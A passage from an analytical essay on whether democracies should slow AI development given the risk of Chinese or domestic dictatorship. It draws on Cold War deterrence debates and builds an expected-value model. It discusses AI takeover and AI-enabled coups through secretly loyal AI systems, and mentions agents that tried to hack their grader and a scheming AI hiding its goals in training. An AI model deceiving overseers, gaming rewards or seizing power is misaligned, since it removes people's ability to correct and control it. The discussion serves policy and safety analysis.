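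Several people questioned whether the two cultures differ as much as the debate assumes. One cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, who used survey data from 87 countries to examine support for personal autonomy, free expression and gender equality. The gap between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel accounted for education and access to information. Like the example of Taiwan, this suggests that the difference lies in who holds power, so it offers little reassurance about a party that no longer needs its people's consent.

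A Chinese lead might also change the chance of AI takeover. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay from June 2026, argues that the CCP might be quicker than Washington to stop a rogue AI because it sees any rival centre of power as a threat. Its evidence is that China has put other goals ahead of AI, for example by refusing Nvidia's H200 chips to help its own chipmakers and by publicising court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. Neither example has much to do with loss of control. The essay also raises the problem, citing Chernobyl, that officials in authoritarian states hide bad news from their superiors.

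OscarD expects a Chinese lead to make AI takeover more likely, because China would probably be only narrowly ahead and still racing the United States, and because fewer people in China have thought hard about misaligned superintelligence. A single state project might end competition among Chinese laboratories, but OscarD thinks this would help only a little. That seems right for a narrow lead, but if the democracies held back for years, China could slow down too without losing its lead.

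### Would rule by an AI be better?

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a Forethought research note that he calls rough, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that takeover by a person or a small group would be worse than takeover by AI. Most people who compare the two assume the opposite.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average human. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers mostly reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a child. He finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest than most people, and expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

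The comparison should be between the AIs and humans that would seize power, who may not be typical. Those AIs could have worse values than those humans even if AIs are better on average. Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of AI, whose values score 90, 80 and 10 out of 100, and three equally likely kinds of human, whose values score 60, 50 and 40. The AIs average 60 and the humans 50. But if only the worst kind of each would seize power, the AI would score 10 and the human 40. People know much less about the values of future AIs than about those of other people, so the range of possible scores for AI is wide and its low end may be very bad.

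Davidson then argues that this overstates the problem. Many agents with good goals would pursue them more effectively if they ran the world. They hold back out of respect for the law, for other people's freedom or, in an AI's case, for human control. An AI takeover would mainly show that developers failed to teach the AI to accept control, and they might still have taught it to care about people. If willingness to take over had nothing to do with the scores in the example, the averages of 60 and 50 would still hold. Davidson thinks the truth lies between these extremes. He also doubts that an AI would want something entirely alien, because he expects humans and AIs to divide the world into similar concepts.

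Someone who seizes absolute power is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI with strange goals would usually have no reason to make anyone suffer. However, Davidson notes that people often behave badly to get or keep something, and a ruler who had everything and feared nobody would have less need to.

His last argument is that an AI able to take over the world would probably handle threats and dangerous technologies competently, whereas a human ruler might blunder into disaster unless the ruler listened to advice from an AI.

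Davidson bases his optimism on systems that developers had trained largely to be pleasant. His main doubt comes from expecting future systems to spend far more of their training on automated tasks that reward only success. Such training might produce AIs that care about efficiency and progress and would fill the future with things of little value to anyone. The swarm of agents that Amodei describes, which attacked unrelated targets and tried to hack its grader, looks more like a product of such training.

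Evan Hubinger made a similar objection in the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. He thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be. This seems to me the most damaging reply, since Davidson's argument is weakest in the worlds where AI takeover is most likely.

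Another commenter raised Hubinger's worry that a scheming AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were. Other systems learn the wrong goal without any plan to deceive, such as a medical system that learned to spot rulers in photographs instead of tumours.

The most common reply was that AI takeover is much more likely than human takeover to kill everyone. Many goals an AI might have would lead to human extinction as a side effect, while almost no competent human wants that. Davidson's defenders answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. Past tyrants needed other people, but a dictator who found AIs more obedient and better company might replace most of humanity. Critics doubted that a dictator would do this, because most of what people want beyond food and shelter involves other people, even if they only want to be feared.

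One critic added that things can still get better while people are alive. A perfect lock-in would rule that out by definition. But extinction is certainly permanent, while a forecast that a regime will last forever could be wrong, and this is a good reason to prefer tyranny to extinction.

Davidson's comparison also fits China imperfectly. He has in mind a person who sets out to seize the world, and such people are unusually ruthless. A Chinese leadership that got ahead because the democracies held back would not have been selected for ruthlessness in the same way, although it would still have to decide to dominate everyone else.

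### What the ranking depends on

Even people who agreed on all these forecasts could rank the futures differently. Suppose the best possible future scores 100, an empty universe scores 0, and OscarD's comfortable dictatorship scores 2. For someone who cares about how much of humanity's potential is realised, the dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction, because nearly all of that potential is lost either way. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or who thinks human survival is valuable in itself, the dictatorship is far better than extinction. The people most impressed by Bostrom's astronomical numbers therefore have the strongest reason to fear a mild tyranny, as well as to accept a long delay.

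People who give most weight to suffering may reach the opposite ranking. A universe without people or other sentient beings contains no suffering, while an obedient AI could carry out a cruel ruler's wishes for ever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from misaligned AI. It attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical movements and regimes. It also attributes 60 per cent to totalitarian states of all kinds, and less than 3 per cent to democracies. The classifications involve much judgement, and democracies were rare for much of that time, but the difference is large.

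On this evidence, the danger depends more on whether a regime is fanatical than on whether it is authoritarian. A LessWrong reply about *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* similarly distinguishes fanatics from conquerors who only want power. Conquerors have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, and they may be willing to bargain or change their minds. China's current leaders seem more pragmatic than Mao, but a permanent regime might later pass to a less pragmatic leader.

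Fanatics who controlled even 1 per cent of the reachable universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. A world divided into lasting blocs is therefore much less reassuring to someone whose priority is preventing suffering than to someone who mainly wants freedom to survive somewhere.

How bad a locked-in dictatorship would be also depends on whether moral progress needs open debate. A ruler could ask a superintelligence what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the answer. If careful reflection leads most people to similar conclusions, even a dictatorship might produce a good future. The fanaticism essay is sceptical. It imagines a theocrat in 2040 who has spent a lifetime torturing dissenters and who thinks becoming a better person means becoming more devout. An AI that served this ruler faithfully might reshape the world to fit the ruler's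 beliefs instead of challenging them. If people find their moral mistakes mainly by arguing with one another, we should expect even a well-meaning dictator to lose most of the future's potential value.

### A democratic lead could also end in dictatorship

Whoever controls a superintelligence in a democracy could use it against the courts, the voters and the opposition. People who want America to stay ahead often overlook this by comparing a Chinese dictatorship with democracy as it is today.

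In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen. A president or chief executive could replace officials, soldiers or staff, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only that leader. A few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a seizure of power. Or somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that the government and the army later came to rely on. If AI systems were doing the AI research, a chief executive could order them to make their successors secretly loyal, and each generation would pass the loyalty on.

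A commenter on the LessWrong question thought a plot like this would need too many people. Dozens of researchers would have to commit a serious crime together, hide it from the state and trust one another not to back out, just to cut the rest of humanity out of the benefits. The commenter found it easier to imagine a single chief executive with a hidden back door. But the commenter assumed that the researchers would be human, and the more of the work AI does, the fewer people a plotter has to recruit.

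The US government might be the greater danger. Several commenters expected it to take over the leading laboratories before they reached superintelligence, much as it would have taken over a private company that was about to build the first atomic bomb. One thought it naive to expect a president who had reached office by seeking power to give it up afterwards.

A coup in a democracy could also turn into an AI takeover. As a commenter on the coups paper pointed out, the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to monitor it. A misaligned system could then keep the power for itself.

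A society could make permanent mistakes even if it stayed democratic. Responding to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist argued that long-term danger often comes from ideas a society has come to treat as neutral and universal, not only from zealots. Factory farming, for example, has continued through generations of free elections. Open debate lets a society correct such mistakes, but doesn't guarantee that it will do so before AI makes them hard to undo.

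A democratic lead still seems better than a Chinese one, because more people would be in a position to stop a would-be dictator. How much better depends on whether those people keep their power as AI takes over the work of governing. One commenter on the LessWrong question thought the best argument for America was that its president would be gone within four years, but that helps only if the next election still decides who controls the AI.

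## What does the Cold War show about holding back against an authoritarian rival?

During the Cold War, the United States twice considered giving up a weapon that the Soviet Union might build anyway. It went ahead with the hydrogen bomb but renounced biological weapons. Philosophers later debated whether the country should give up nuclear weapons altogether. Their dispute resembles the one about AI because, in both cases, the policy that would make one catastrophe less likely would also make domination by an authoritarian state more likely.

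### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build one. At the end of October, the committee advised against it (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

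The committee thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. It expected the bomb to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. Designers could make the explosion larger still by adding deuterium, a cheap fuel, so its size was limited only by the weight an aircraft could carry. Delivering the bomb by ship would remove that limit.

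Six of the eight members who signed wanted to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They doubted that the Soviets would have one within a decade, and thought an American programme wouldn't deter them from trying. If the Soviets built and used one, they argued, "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective". The six also hoped that American restraint would set an example, but their argument about safety didn't depend on other countries following it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

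The committee wanted to hold back on only one weapon. In the same report, it urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material, even if doing so was expensive.

The "large stock" was weaker than the phrase suggests. In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1984) notes that the United States had at most 50 atomic bombs in 1948. An official study in 1949 concluded that even 100 accurate hits could not stop the Red Army from moving west. In a practice night raid on Dayton, Ohio, no American bomber completed its mission as planned. But the committee was thinking about a Soviet hydrogen bomb that was still years away, and by the mid-1950s the United States had more than 2,000 atomic bombs.

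The physicist Herbert York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, describes the fear among the bomb's supporters that America would become a second-class power if only the Soviets had it. The members of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed, and the commission's 1949 report, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, referred the question to President Truman. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three senior advisers for a few minutes and asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he announced that day that the work would continue.

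The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviets exploded a smaller device that got part of its energy from fusion, and in 1955 they tested a full hydrogen bomb.

York, who ran one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1950s, concluded that the committee had been basically right. A rough calculation supports him. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's decision to their first test. If they had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then worked at the same pace, they would have tested a hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviets. They might have taken longer, since the design depended on an idea Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had in 1951. But they would still have had their atomic bombs, including a type tested in 1952 that was more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. A six-month lag would have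 been frightening but would hardly have left them at the Soviet Union's mercy.

### Would Stalin have held back too?

Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb in 1948. The Soviet government formally ordered one built in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman announced that the United States would develop its own. The American decision may therefore have sped up the Soviet programme, but it didn't start it.

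Andrei Sakharov, the main designer of the 1953 device, later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he dismissed the idea that American restraint would have changed anything. He thought Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme, would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on to exploit it either way.

Sakharov knew the programme from the inside, but he was 28 in 1949 and did not advise Stalin, so his view of the leadership is an informed guess. If he was right, the committee's hope of setting an example was naive. Its argument about reprisals still holds, because the committee had already allowed for a Soviet bomb.

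Renouncing a weapon is easier when it might not work. Oppenheimer changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb once Teller's work had shown that it was feasible. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes this largely to his belief that the Soviets would inevitably build one. He also testified in 1954 that the report would have had a different tone if the committee had known what it knew by early 1951.

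### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviets to do the same. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and American nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, so poorer countries might have learned from a large American programme how to make a weapon of mass destruction.

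In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union then enlarged its programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made drugs and vaccines. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. One plant in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

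Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. Sakharov expected the same reaction from Stalin.

The Soviet Union hid most of a vast violation for some 15 years, though the secret nearly came out in April 1979, when a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce biological weapons, at first found that plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had already defected to Britain in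 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it in 1992.

The Soviet Union gained very little from its biological weapons program. Anthrax could kill huge numbers of people, but it couldn't hold territory, and an attack on America would still have risked nuclear retaliation. Soviet leaders also couldn't use the weapons to frighten other countries into concessions while denying they had them.

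Nixon could tolerate being cheated because the weapon he gave up was unlikely to decide a war. His decision is therefore poor evidence that a country could safely give up a technology that might bring dominance. The episode is much stronger evidence that an authoritarian government may break a promise on an enormous scale when nobody can inspect its laboratories.

### Should America have disarmed alone?

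The restraint the committee proposed and the restraint Nixon carried out both relied on a threat of nuclear retaliation. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a country that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and undo none of the harm. He argues that it can be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to act on it, and that a rational and morally good leader could not form it.

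Other arguments concerned the risk of nuclear war if America kept its nuclear weapons and the risk of Soviet domination if it gave them up while the Soviets kept theirs. Any such domination would probably come through nuclear blackmail, which means threatening to destroy cities unless a country gives in.

Lackey supported disarmament in "Missiles and Morals" (1982), and *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarises the argument. He estimated that a war between two nuclear powers would kill at least 15 times as many people as a Soviet nuclear attack on a disarmed America. Keeping the weapons would therefore save lives on average only if it made war less than one-fifteenth as likely as such an attack. If a disarmed America faced a 30 per cent chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2 per cent, and Lackey didn't believe it was that effective.

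This is an *expected-utility* argument. It multiplies how bad each outcome is by how likely it is, and selects the policy with the best total. Using it requires at least the ratio between the two probabilities. It also requires counting everything that matters. The version with the factor of 15 counts only deaths, so a bloodless Soviet takeover would add nothing to the total, although Lackey considered blackmail elsewhere in the original paper.

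Kavka had proposed a different rule in "Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice" (1980). He thought nobody had reliable numbers for these risks, though people might be able to say which of two disasters was worse and which was more likely. In that situation, his *disaster avoidance principle* recommends the policy with the best chance of avoiding every disaster, even if that policy carries a higher risk of the worst one. Kavka favoured deterrence because he thought a disarmed America was more likely to be dominated than an armed America was to fight a nuclear war.

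McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, shows that this comparison isn't enough. America could also fall under Soviet domination while it had nuclear weapons, or suffer a nuclear war after giving them up. Kavka's conclusion is safe only if war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. Otherwise somebody has to add up the actual probabilities. These invented figures show why:

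| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Disarmament, if the Soviets are aggressive | 1% | 20% | 21% |
| Disarmament, if they are more cautious | 1% | 12% | 13% |

The four risks rank the same whether the Soviets are aggressive or cautious. From most to least likely, they are domination after disarmament, war under deterrence, domination under deterrence, and war after disarmament. But Kavka's principle favours deterrence if the Soviets are aggressive and disarmament if they are cautious. Knowing which risk is bigger therefore isn't enough to choose between the two policies, and applying the principle can require some of the numbers it was meant to avoid.

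The expected-utility rule may give a different answer from Kavka's even when both are applied to the same numbers. Against aggressive Soviets, disarmament cuts the chance of war by 9 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 15. Under the expected-utility rule, disarmament is still the better choice if war is more than about 1.7 times as bad as domination.

McMahan's own rule falls between the two. It favours a policy that makes the worse disaster less likely, unless that policy raises the probability of the other disaster by significantly more. The rule requires only rough estimates of how much each risk would change, but people who disagree about Soviet intentions will disagree about those estimates too.

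Kavka accepted a limit to his principle. If deterrence was likely to end in war, he wrote, avoiding disaster was "a rather forlorn hope", and the aim should be to make the disaster smaller. McMahan thought the risk of war over the next 30 years was high enough for this limit to matter. The fact that no nuclear war came doesn't prove him wrong, because even with a steady risk of 1 per cent a year, the world would get through 40 years without one about two times out of three.

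### What could anyone know?

In "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament" (1983), Kavka questioned whether disarming alone would be as safe as Lackey believed. Lackey replied to him and another critic, Russell Hardin, in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Kavka had designed his principle for people who lack the numerical estimates that Lackey's argument depended on.

Lackey thought that moral arguments about deterrence should consider probabilities even when they were uncertain. He complained in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* that the philosopher Anthony Kenny compared how terrible the outcomes were without asking how likely they were. Many people believed that the Soviet Union would almost certainly attack if America disarmed. Lackey (1986) thought it better to argue at length that such estimates were false than to say that nobody knew the probabilities.

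Confident estimates can do harm. Between 1945 and 1948 Bertrand Russell repeatedly called for America to threaten the Soviet Union with atomic war while only America had the bomb. He wrote that he would prefer atomic war to "universal domination" by a government as evil as the Nazis. He also came to think that a short, one-sided war would be better than a two-sided war later. When an audience member asked in 1948 how he knew it would be short, Russell answered that people who knew had told him. They were wrong, as the figures for American bombs and bombers show. Lackey thinks the likely result would have been a massacre in Russia followed by Soviet occupation of western Europe.

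McMahan also allowed for a middle course called minimal deterrence, in which America would keep only enough nuclear weapons to deter a nuclear attack. He thought this might reduce the risk of war without increasing the risk of domination. It would also let America see how the Soviets responded before deciding whether to disarm further. The advisers of 1949 had similarly proposed giving up one weapon while strengthening the arsenal that would protect the country if the Soviets did not give it up too.

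### How far the comparison reaches

Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down faces the same problem of judging small or unknown probabilities of enormous losses. The testimony of Sakharov and Alibek also applies, at least as a warning that a rival may suspect a trick when a democracy says it is holding back, particularly if the rival can't check. A policy that would be disastrous if China didn't reciprocate needs stronger support than the hope that it will, even though China today isn't Stalin's Soviet Union and a country that is mainly following the leader has less reason to race ahead.

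Training a dangerous AI model could be harder to detect than testing a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi could rely on other countries detecting a test. A data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one serving ordinary customers, just as a weapons laboratory could look like a vaccine institute. Large data centres are still difficult to hide completely.

Superintelligence differs from a hydrogen bomb in a way that strengthens the case for restraint. If the Soviet government had broken a promise not to build the bomb, it would have gained a weapon it controlled, but a government that rushes to build superintelligence may lose control of it, because the system could have aims of its own. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a closer parallel, because the anthrax killed people in the country that made it. Soviet leaders continued their biological weapons program after the accident, so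 the danger to a state that cheats may not be enough to deter it.

The advisers also saw no civilian use for a hydrogen bomb, so renouncing it meant giving up fairly little. Holding back AI delays medicines and other benefits as well as weapons, and it is harder to define exactly what a country has promised not to build.

Nuclear deterrence often works even when one side has far more weapons. A country with 200 bombs that can survive an attack may deter a country with 2,000, so a few months' delay in building the hydrogen bomb would have mattered little. The same delay in building AI could put a country much further behind, because AI, unlike a hydrogen bomb, can help build its successor. How dangerous this would be depends on whether nuclear weapons still deter a country with much better AI. If they do, a democracy that fell behind would be more like America without the hydrogen bomb than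 America without any nuclear weapons.

Although the philosophers disagreed, they also expected any Soviet empire to end eventually. McMahan argued that nuclear war was the worse disaster partly because it might end the human race, while Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever". He thought the Soviets would find it almost impossible to control a large and hostile American population. He added that Soviet rule would change who met and had children, so eventually everybody alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't say it had made them worse off. He thought there would still be an impersonal reason to want a freer world, but a stronger one to want people to exist at all.

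The Soviet Union broke up eight years after McMahan wrote this, though it might have lasted longer if it had dominated every freer country its citizens could compare it with. A regime with obedient AI police and soldiers could control a hostile population much more easily. If such a regime could last forever, McMahan's argument that existence matters more than freedom would still apply, but he could no longer count on the domination ending.

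## Does the asymmetry survive once lock-in is counted?

The Cold War philosophers found that they couldn't tell which policy was safer just by ranking the dangers. They also needed rough numbers for each one. Supporters of the asymmetry could avoid this when comparing a permanent loss with a temporary one. But if overcaution can also lead to a permanent loss, they have to estimate how likely and how bad each loss is. A small model shows which of these estimates matter most.

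### The model

Give a good future, in which people control AI and nobody rules them permanently, a value of 1. Give AI takeover a value of 0. The model has five other numbers:

- *p* is the chance that alignment is easy, so that developers who press on get it right anyway.
- *q* is the chance that, if alignment is easy, holding back ends in a rival's permanent rule.
- *v* is the value of the future under that rule. It is negative if the future is worse than AI takeover.
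- *m* is the chance of takeover if alignment is not easy and the democracies press on.
- *r* is the chance of takeover if alignment is not easy and they hold back.

Leave aside the cost of delay for now. If alignment is easy, pressing on leads to a good future, worth 1. Holding back leads there too, except that with probability *q* it leads to a future worth only *v*, so on average it loses *q*(1 − *v*). If alignment is not easy, pressing on is worth 1 − *m* on average and holding back is worth 1 − *r*, so holding back gains *m* − *r*. Weighting each result by its probability, holding back is better when

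(1 − *p*)(*m* − *r*) > *p* × *q* × (1 − *v*).

The left side is the expected cost of undercaution and the right side is the expected cost of overcaution. They are equal when

*p* = (*m* − *r*) / [(*m* − *r*) + *q*(1 − *v*)].

This is the break-even value of *p*, the chance that alignment is easy. The democracies should hold back if *p* is below it and press on if *p* is above it. The original asymmetry rests on the assumption that *q* is zero, which puts the break-even at 100 per cent. Any restraint that makes takeover less likely is then worthwhile, even if alignment is probably easy.

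### Four cases

The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Case | *m* − *r* | *q* | *v* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint rarely leads to a rival's rule, which would be bad but better than takeover | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 88% |
| Restraint leads to a rival's rule half the time, and that is as bad as takeover | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 38% |
| The same, but the rival's rule is much worse than takeover | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1 | 23% |
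| The rival's rule is as bad as takeover, and restraint hardly reduces the risk of takeover | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 9% |

In the top row, the asymmetry still justifies caution, even though overcaution can now do permanent harm. Somebody who is 80 per cent sure that alignment is easy should hold back in that row but press on in the second.

Most of the drop from 88 to 38 per cent comes from *q*. Lowering *v* from 0.2 to 0 alone would move the break-even only to 86 per cent, while raising *q* from 0.05 to 0.5 alone would move it to 43. Whether a dictatorship would be slightly better or slightly worse than extinction therefore matters less than the value of *q*, though *v* would matter more if the dictatorship were hellish or quite tolerable.

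When *v* is 0, the two disasters count equally, and the best policy is the one with the lowest total chance of disaster. Kavka's disaster avoidance principle leads to the same choice.

### When the rival carries on regardless

The bottom row differs from the second only in how much restraint reduces the risk of takeover. A determined rival can make that reduction very small. If China keeps building superintelligence at full speed while the democracies hold back, it may lose control of its AI just as they might have lost control of theirs, so *r* stays close to *m*. China is also more likely to take the lead, which raises *q*.

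Suppose that, if alignment is not easy, pressing on leads to takeover 40 per cent of the time. The risk falls to 10 per cent if both sides hold back, and to 35 per cent if only the democracies do. Suppose also that *q* is 0.05 when both hold back and 0.5 when China races, and that *v* is 0. The break-even probability that alignment is easy is then 86 per cent if China also holds back and 9 per cent if it races. Someone who thinks alignment is as likely to be easy as not should hold back if China does and press on if China races, so the rival's conduct can matter as much as the difficulty of alignment.

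A government may have to decide whether to hold back before it knows what China will do. With the same numbers, if there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is easy, holding back is worthwhile when China is at least 64 per cent likely to do the same. This threshold falls to 21 per cent if the chance that alignment is easy is only 20 per cent, and rises to 95 per cent if that chance is 80 per cent.

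*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case in which the race is already under way, the loser gets almost nothing, and a disaster ruins both sides whoever causes it. A country that waits still faces ruin if its rival's AI goes wrong, so the risk of ruin is part of the payoff from both waiting and deploying, and it cancels out when the country compares them. Making the possible disaster bigger therefore doesn't deter either side. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which rational countries deploy AI even though they expect a net loss.

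In the terms above, *r* equals *m* for Tan's countries, so the break-even is zero. But the risk cancels out completely only if the rival is sure to go ahead and its AI is just as likely to cause a disaster. A country that is more careful than its rival, or can persuade the rival to wait, is in a better position.

### What the simple version leaves out

The model assumes that pressing on never leads to dictatorship, which is too optimistic about the democracies. They might press on and still lose the race, or win it and fall to a dictator at home. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing makes domestic dictatorship more likely, because a government rushing to win would build superintelligence in secret and without public input.

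Let *k* be the chance that pressing on ends in permanent dictatorship by any of these routes, and suppose that all such dictatorships are equally bad. Only the extra risk, *q* − *k*, then counts against restraint. If *q* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2, the break-even in the second case rises from 38 to 50 per cent. If *k* is as large as *q*, the authoritarian objection disappears, because pressing on is just as likely to end in permanent dictatorship.

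A democratic future might also be disappointing. It might be worth only 0.5, for example, because voters go on tolerating something like factory farming. This weakens the case for beating China if *v* is positive. With *v* at 0.2 and the other numbers from the second case, the break-even rises from 43 to 50 per cent. With *v* at 0 it stays the same, since takeover and tyranny both destroy the same, smaller amount of value. With *v* at −1 it falls from 23 to 17 per cent, because the loss from a takeover is halved while the loss from a cruel dictatorship is nearly as large as before.

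Delay also loses value. On the billion-year view in Bostrom's calculation, the loss is too small to matter here, but it matters more to someone who cares only about people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If a good future would have given them nearly everything worth having, a ten-year delay loses 0.075 on the model's scale and lowers the second break-even from 38 to 28 per cent. But the same person would probably put *v* well above 0, because most people alive today might live through a dictatorship. At *v* = 0.5, the break-even rises to 41 per cent.

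In worlds where alignment is not easy, restraint can also add to the danger, which the model assumes it cannot do. Correcting this assumption weakens the asymmetry more than any other correction. A careful rival might solve a moderately hard alignment problem during a long democratic pause, or copy a solution that the democracies had published. If the chance of this ending in the rival's permanent rule is *u*, the gain from restraint shrinks from *m* − *r* to *m* − *r* − *u*(1 − *v*). With *u* at 0.1, the break-even in the second case falls from 38 to 29 per cent. With *u* at 0.3, it falls to zero, and restraint does no good on balance even if alignment is certain to be hard.

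### War as a cost of racing

So far the model has compared two disasters, but a race could also cause a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if the United States raced China, it would risk losing the race, provoking a war that might turn nuclear, and losing control of AI.

They describe several ways in which a race could lead to war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some governments might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and a weaker state falling behind might find the idea attractive. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers.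 A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack the other to stop its AI programme, partly for the same reasons as the critics of MAIM and partly because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. But they don't think anyone can rule out an attack, because America risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly.

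Katzke and Futerman are more confident that racing is dangerous. They argue that a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its nuclear-armed rivals don't understand what superintelligence would do, can't tell how close it is, or think they might build it first. If the rivals don't understand what it would do, there is no race. Keeping them from knowing how close it is would be hard, because data centres are difficult to hide. And if the rivals still think they might win, the race is too close to leave time for safety.

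This argument works only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, which James Fearon doubts. But anyone who cites that advantage as a reason to race should accept that it also makes war more likely.

To add war to the model, let *w* be the increase in the chance of a catastrophic war from pressing on, and *b* the share of the future's value that such a war would destroy. Holding back then gains about *w* × *b* whether or not alignment is easy. If *w* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.5, the break-even rises from 38 to 41 per cent in the second case and from 9 to 14 per cent in the last.

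If only one side holds back, *w* may not be positive. If China kept going and took the lead, the democracies would be the ones tempted to attack. Restraint clearly reduces the risk of war only if it leads the rival to slow down. Rendall and colleagues think it might because, like Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, they doubt that China is racing and fear that American talk of a race could start one. If they are right, restraint would also lower *q*, and in the four cases lowering *q* made far more difference than war does here.

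They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to win a lead and use part of it for safety. For the plan to work, China would have to refrain from attacking before America reached superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. This last condition matters for the model because a lead reduces *m* only if it is used for safety.

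### What the published models assume about the loser

People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if neither does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the familiar claim that if we don't build it, China will assumes this structure, and disputes that the race has it. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on what happens to the loser, and researchers have made very different assumptions about that.

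*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the race. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. More safety makes a team slower, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The *v* in the model above therefore equals 1 − *e*.

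Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, where *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). With two teams and *μ* = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster. (If each team knows exactly how capable both are, the risks are 67 and 42 per cent.)

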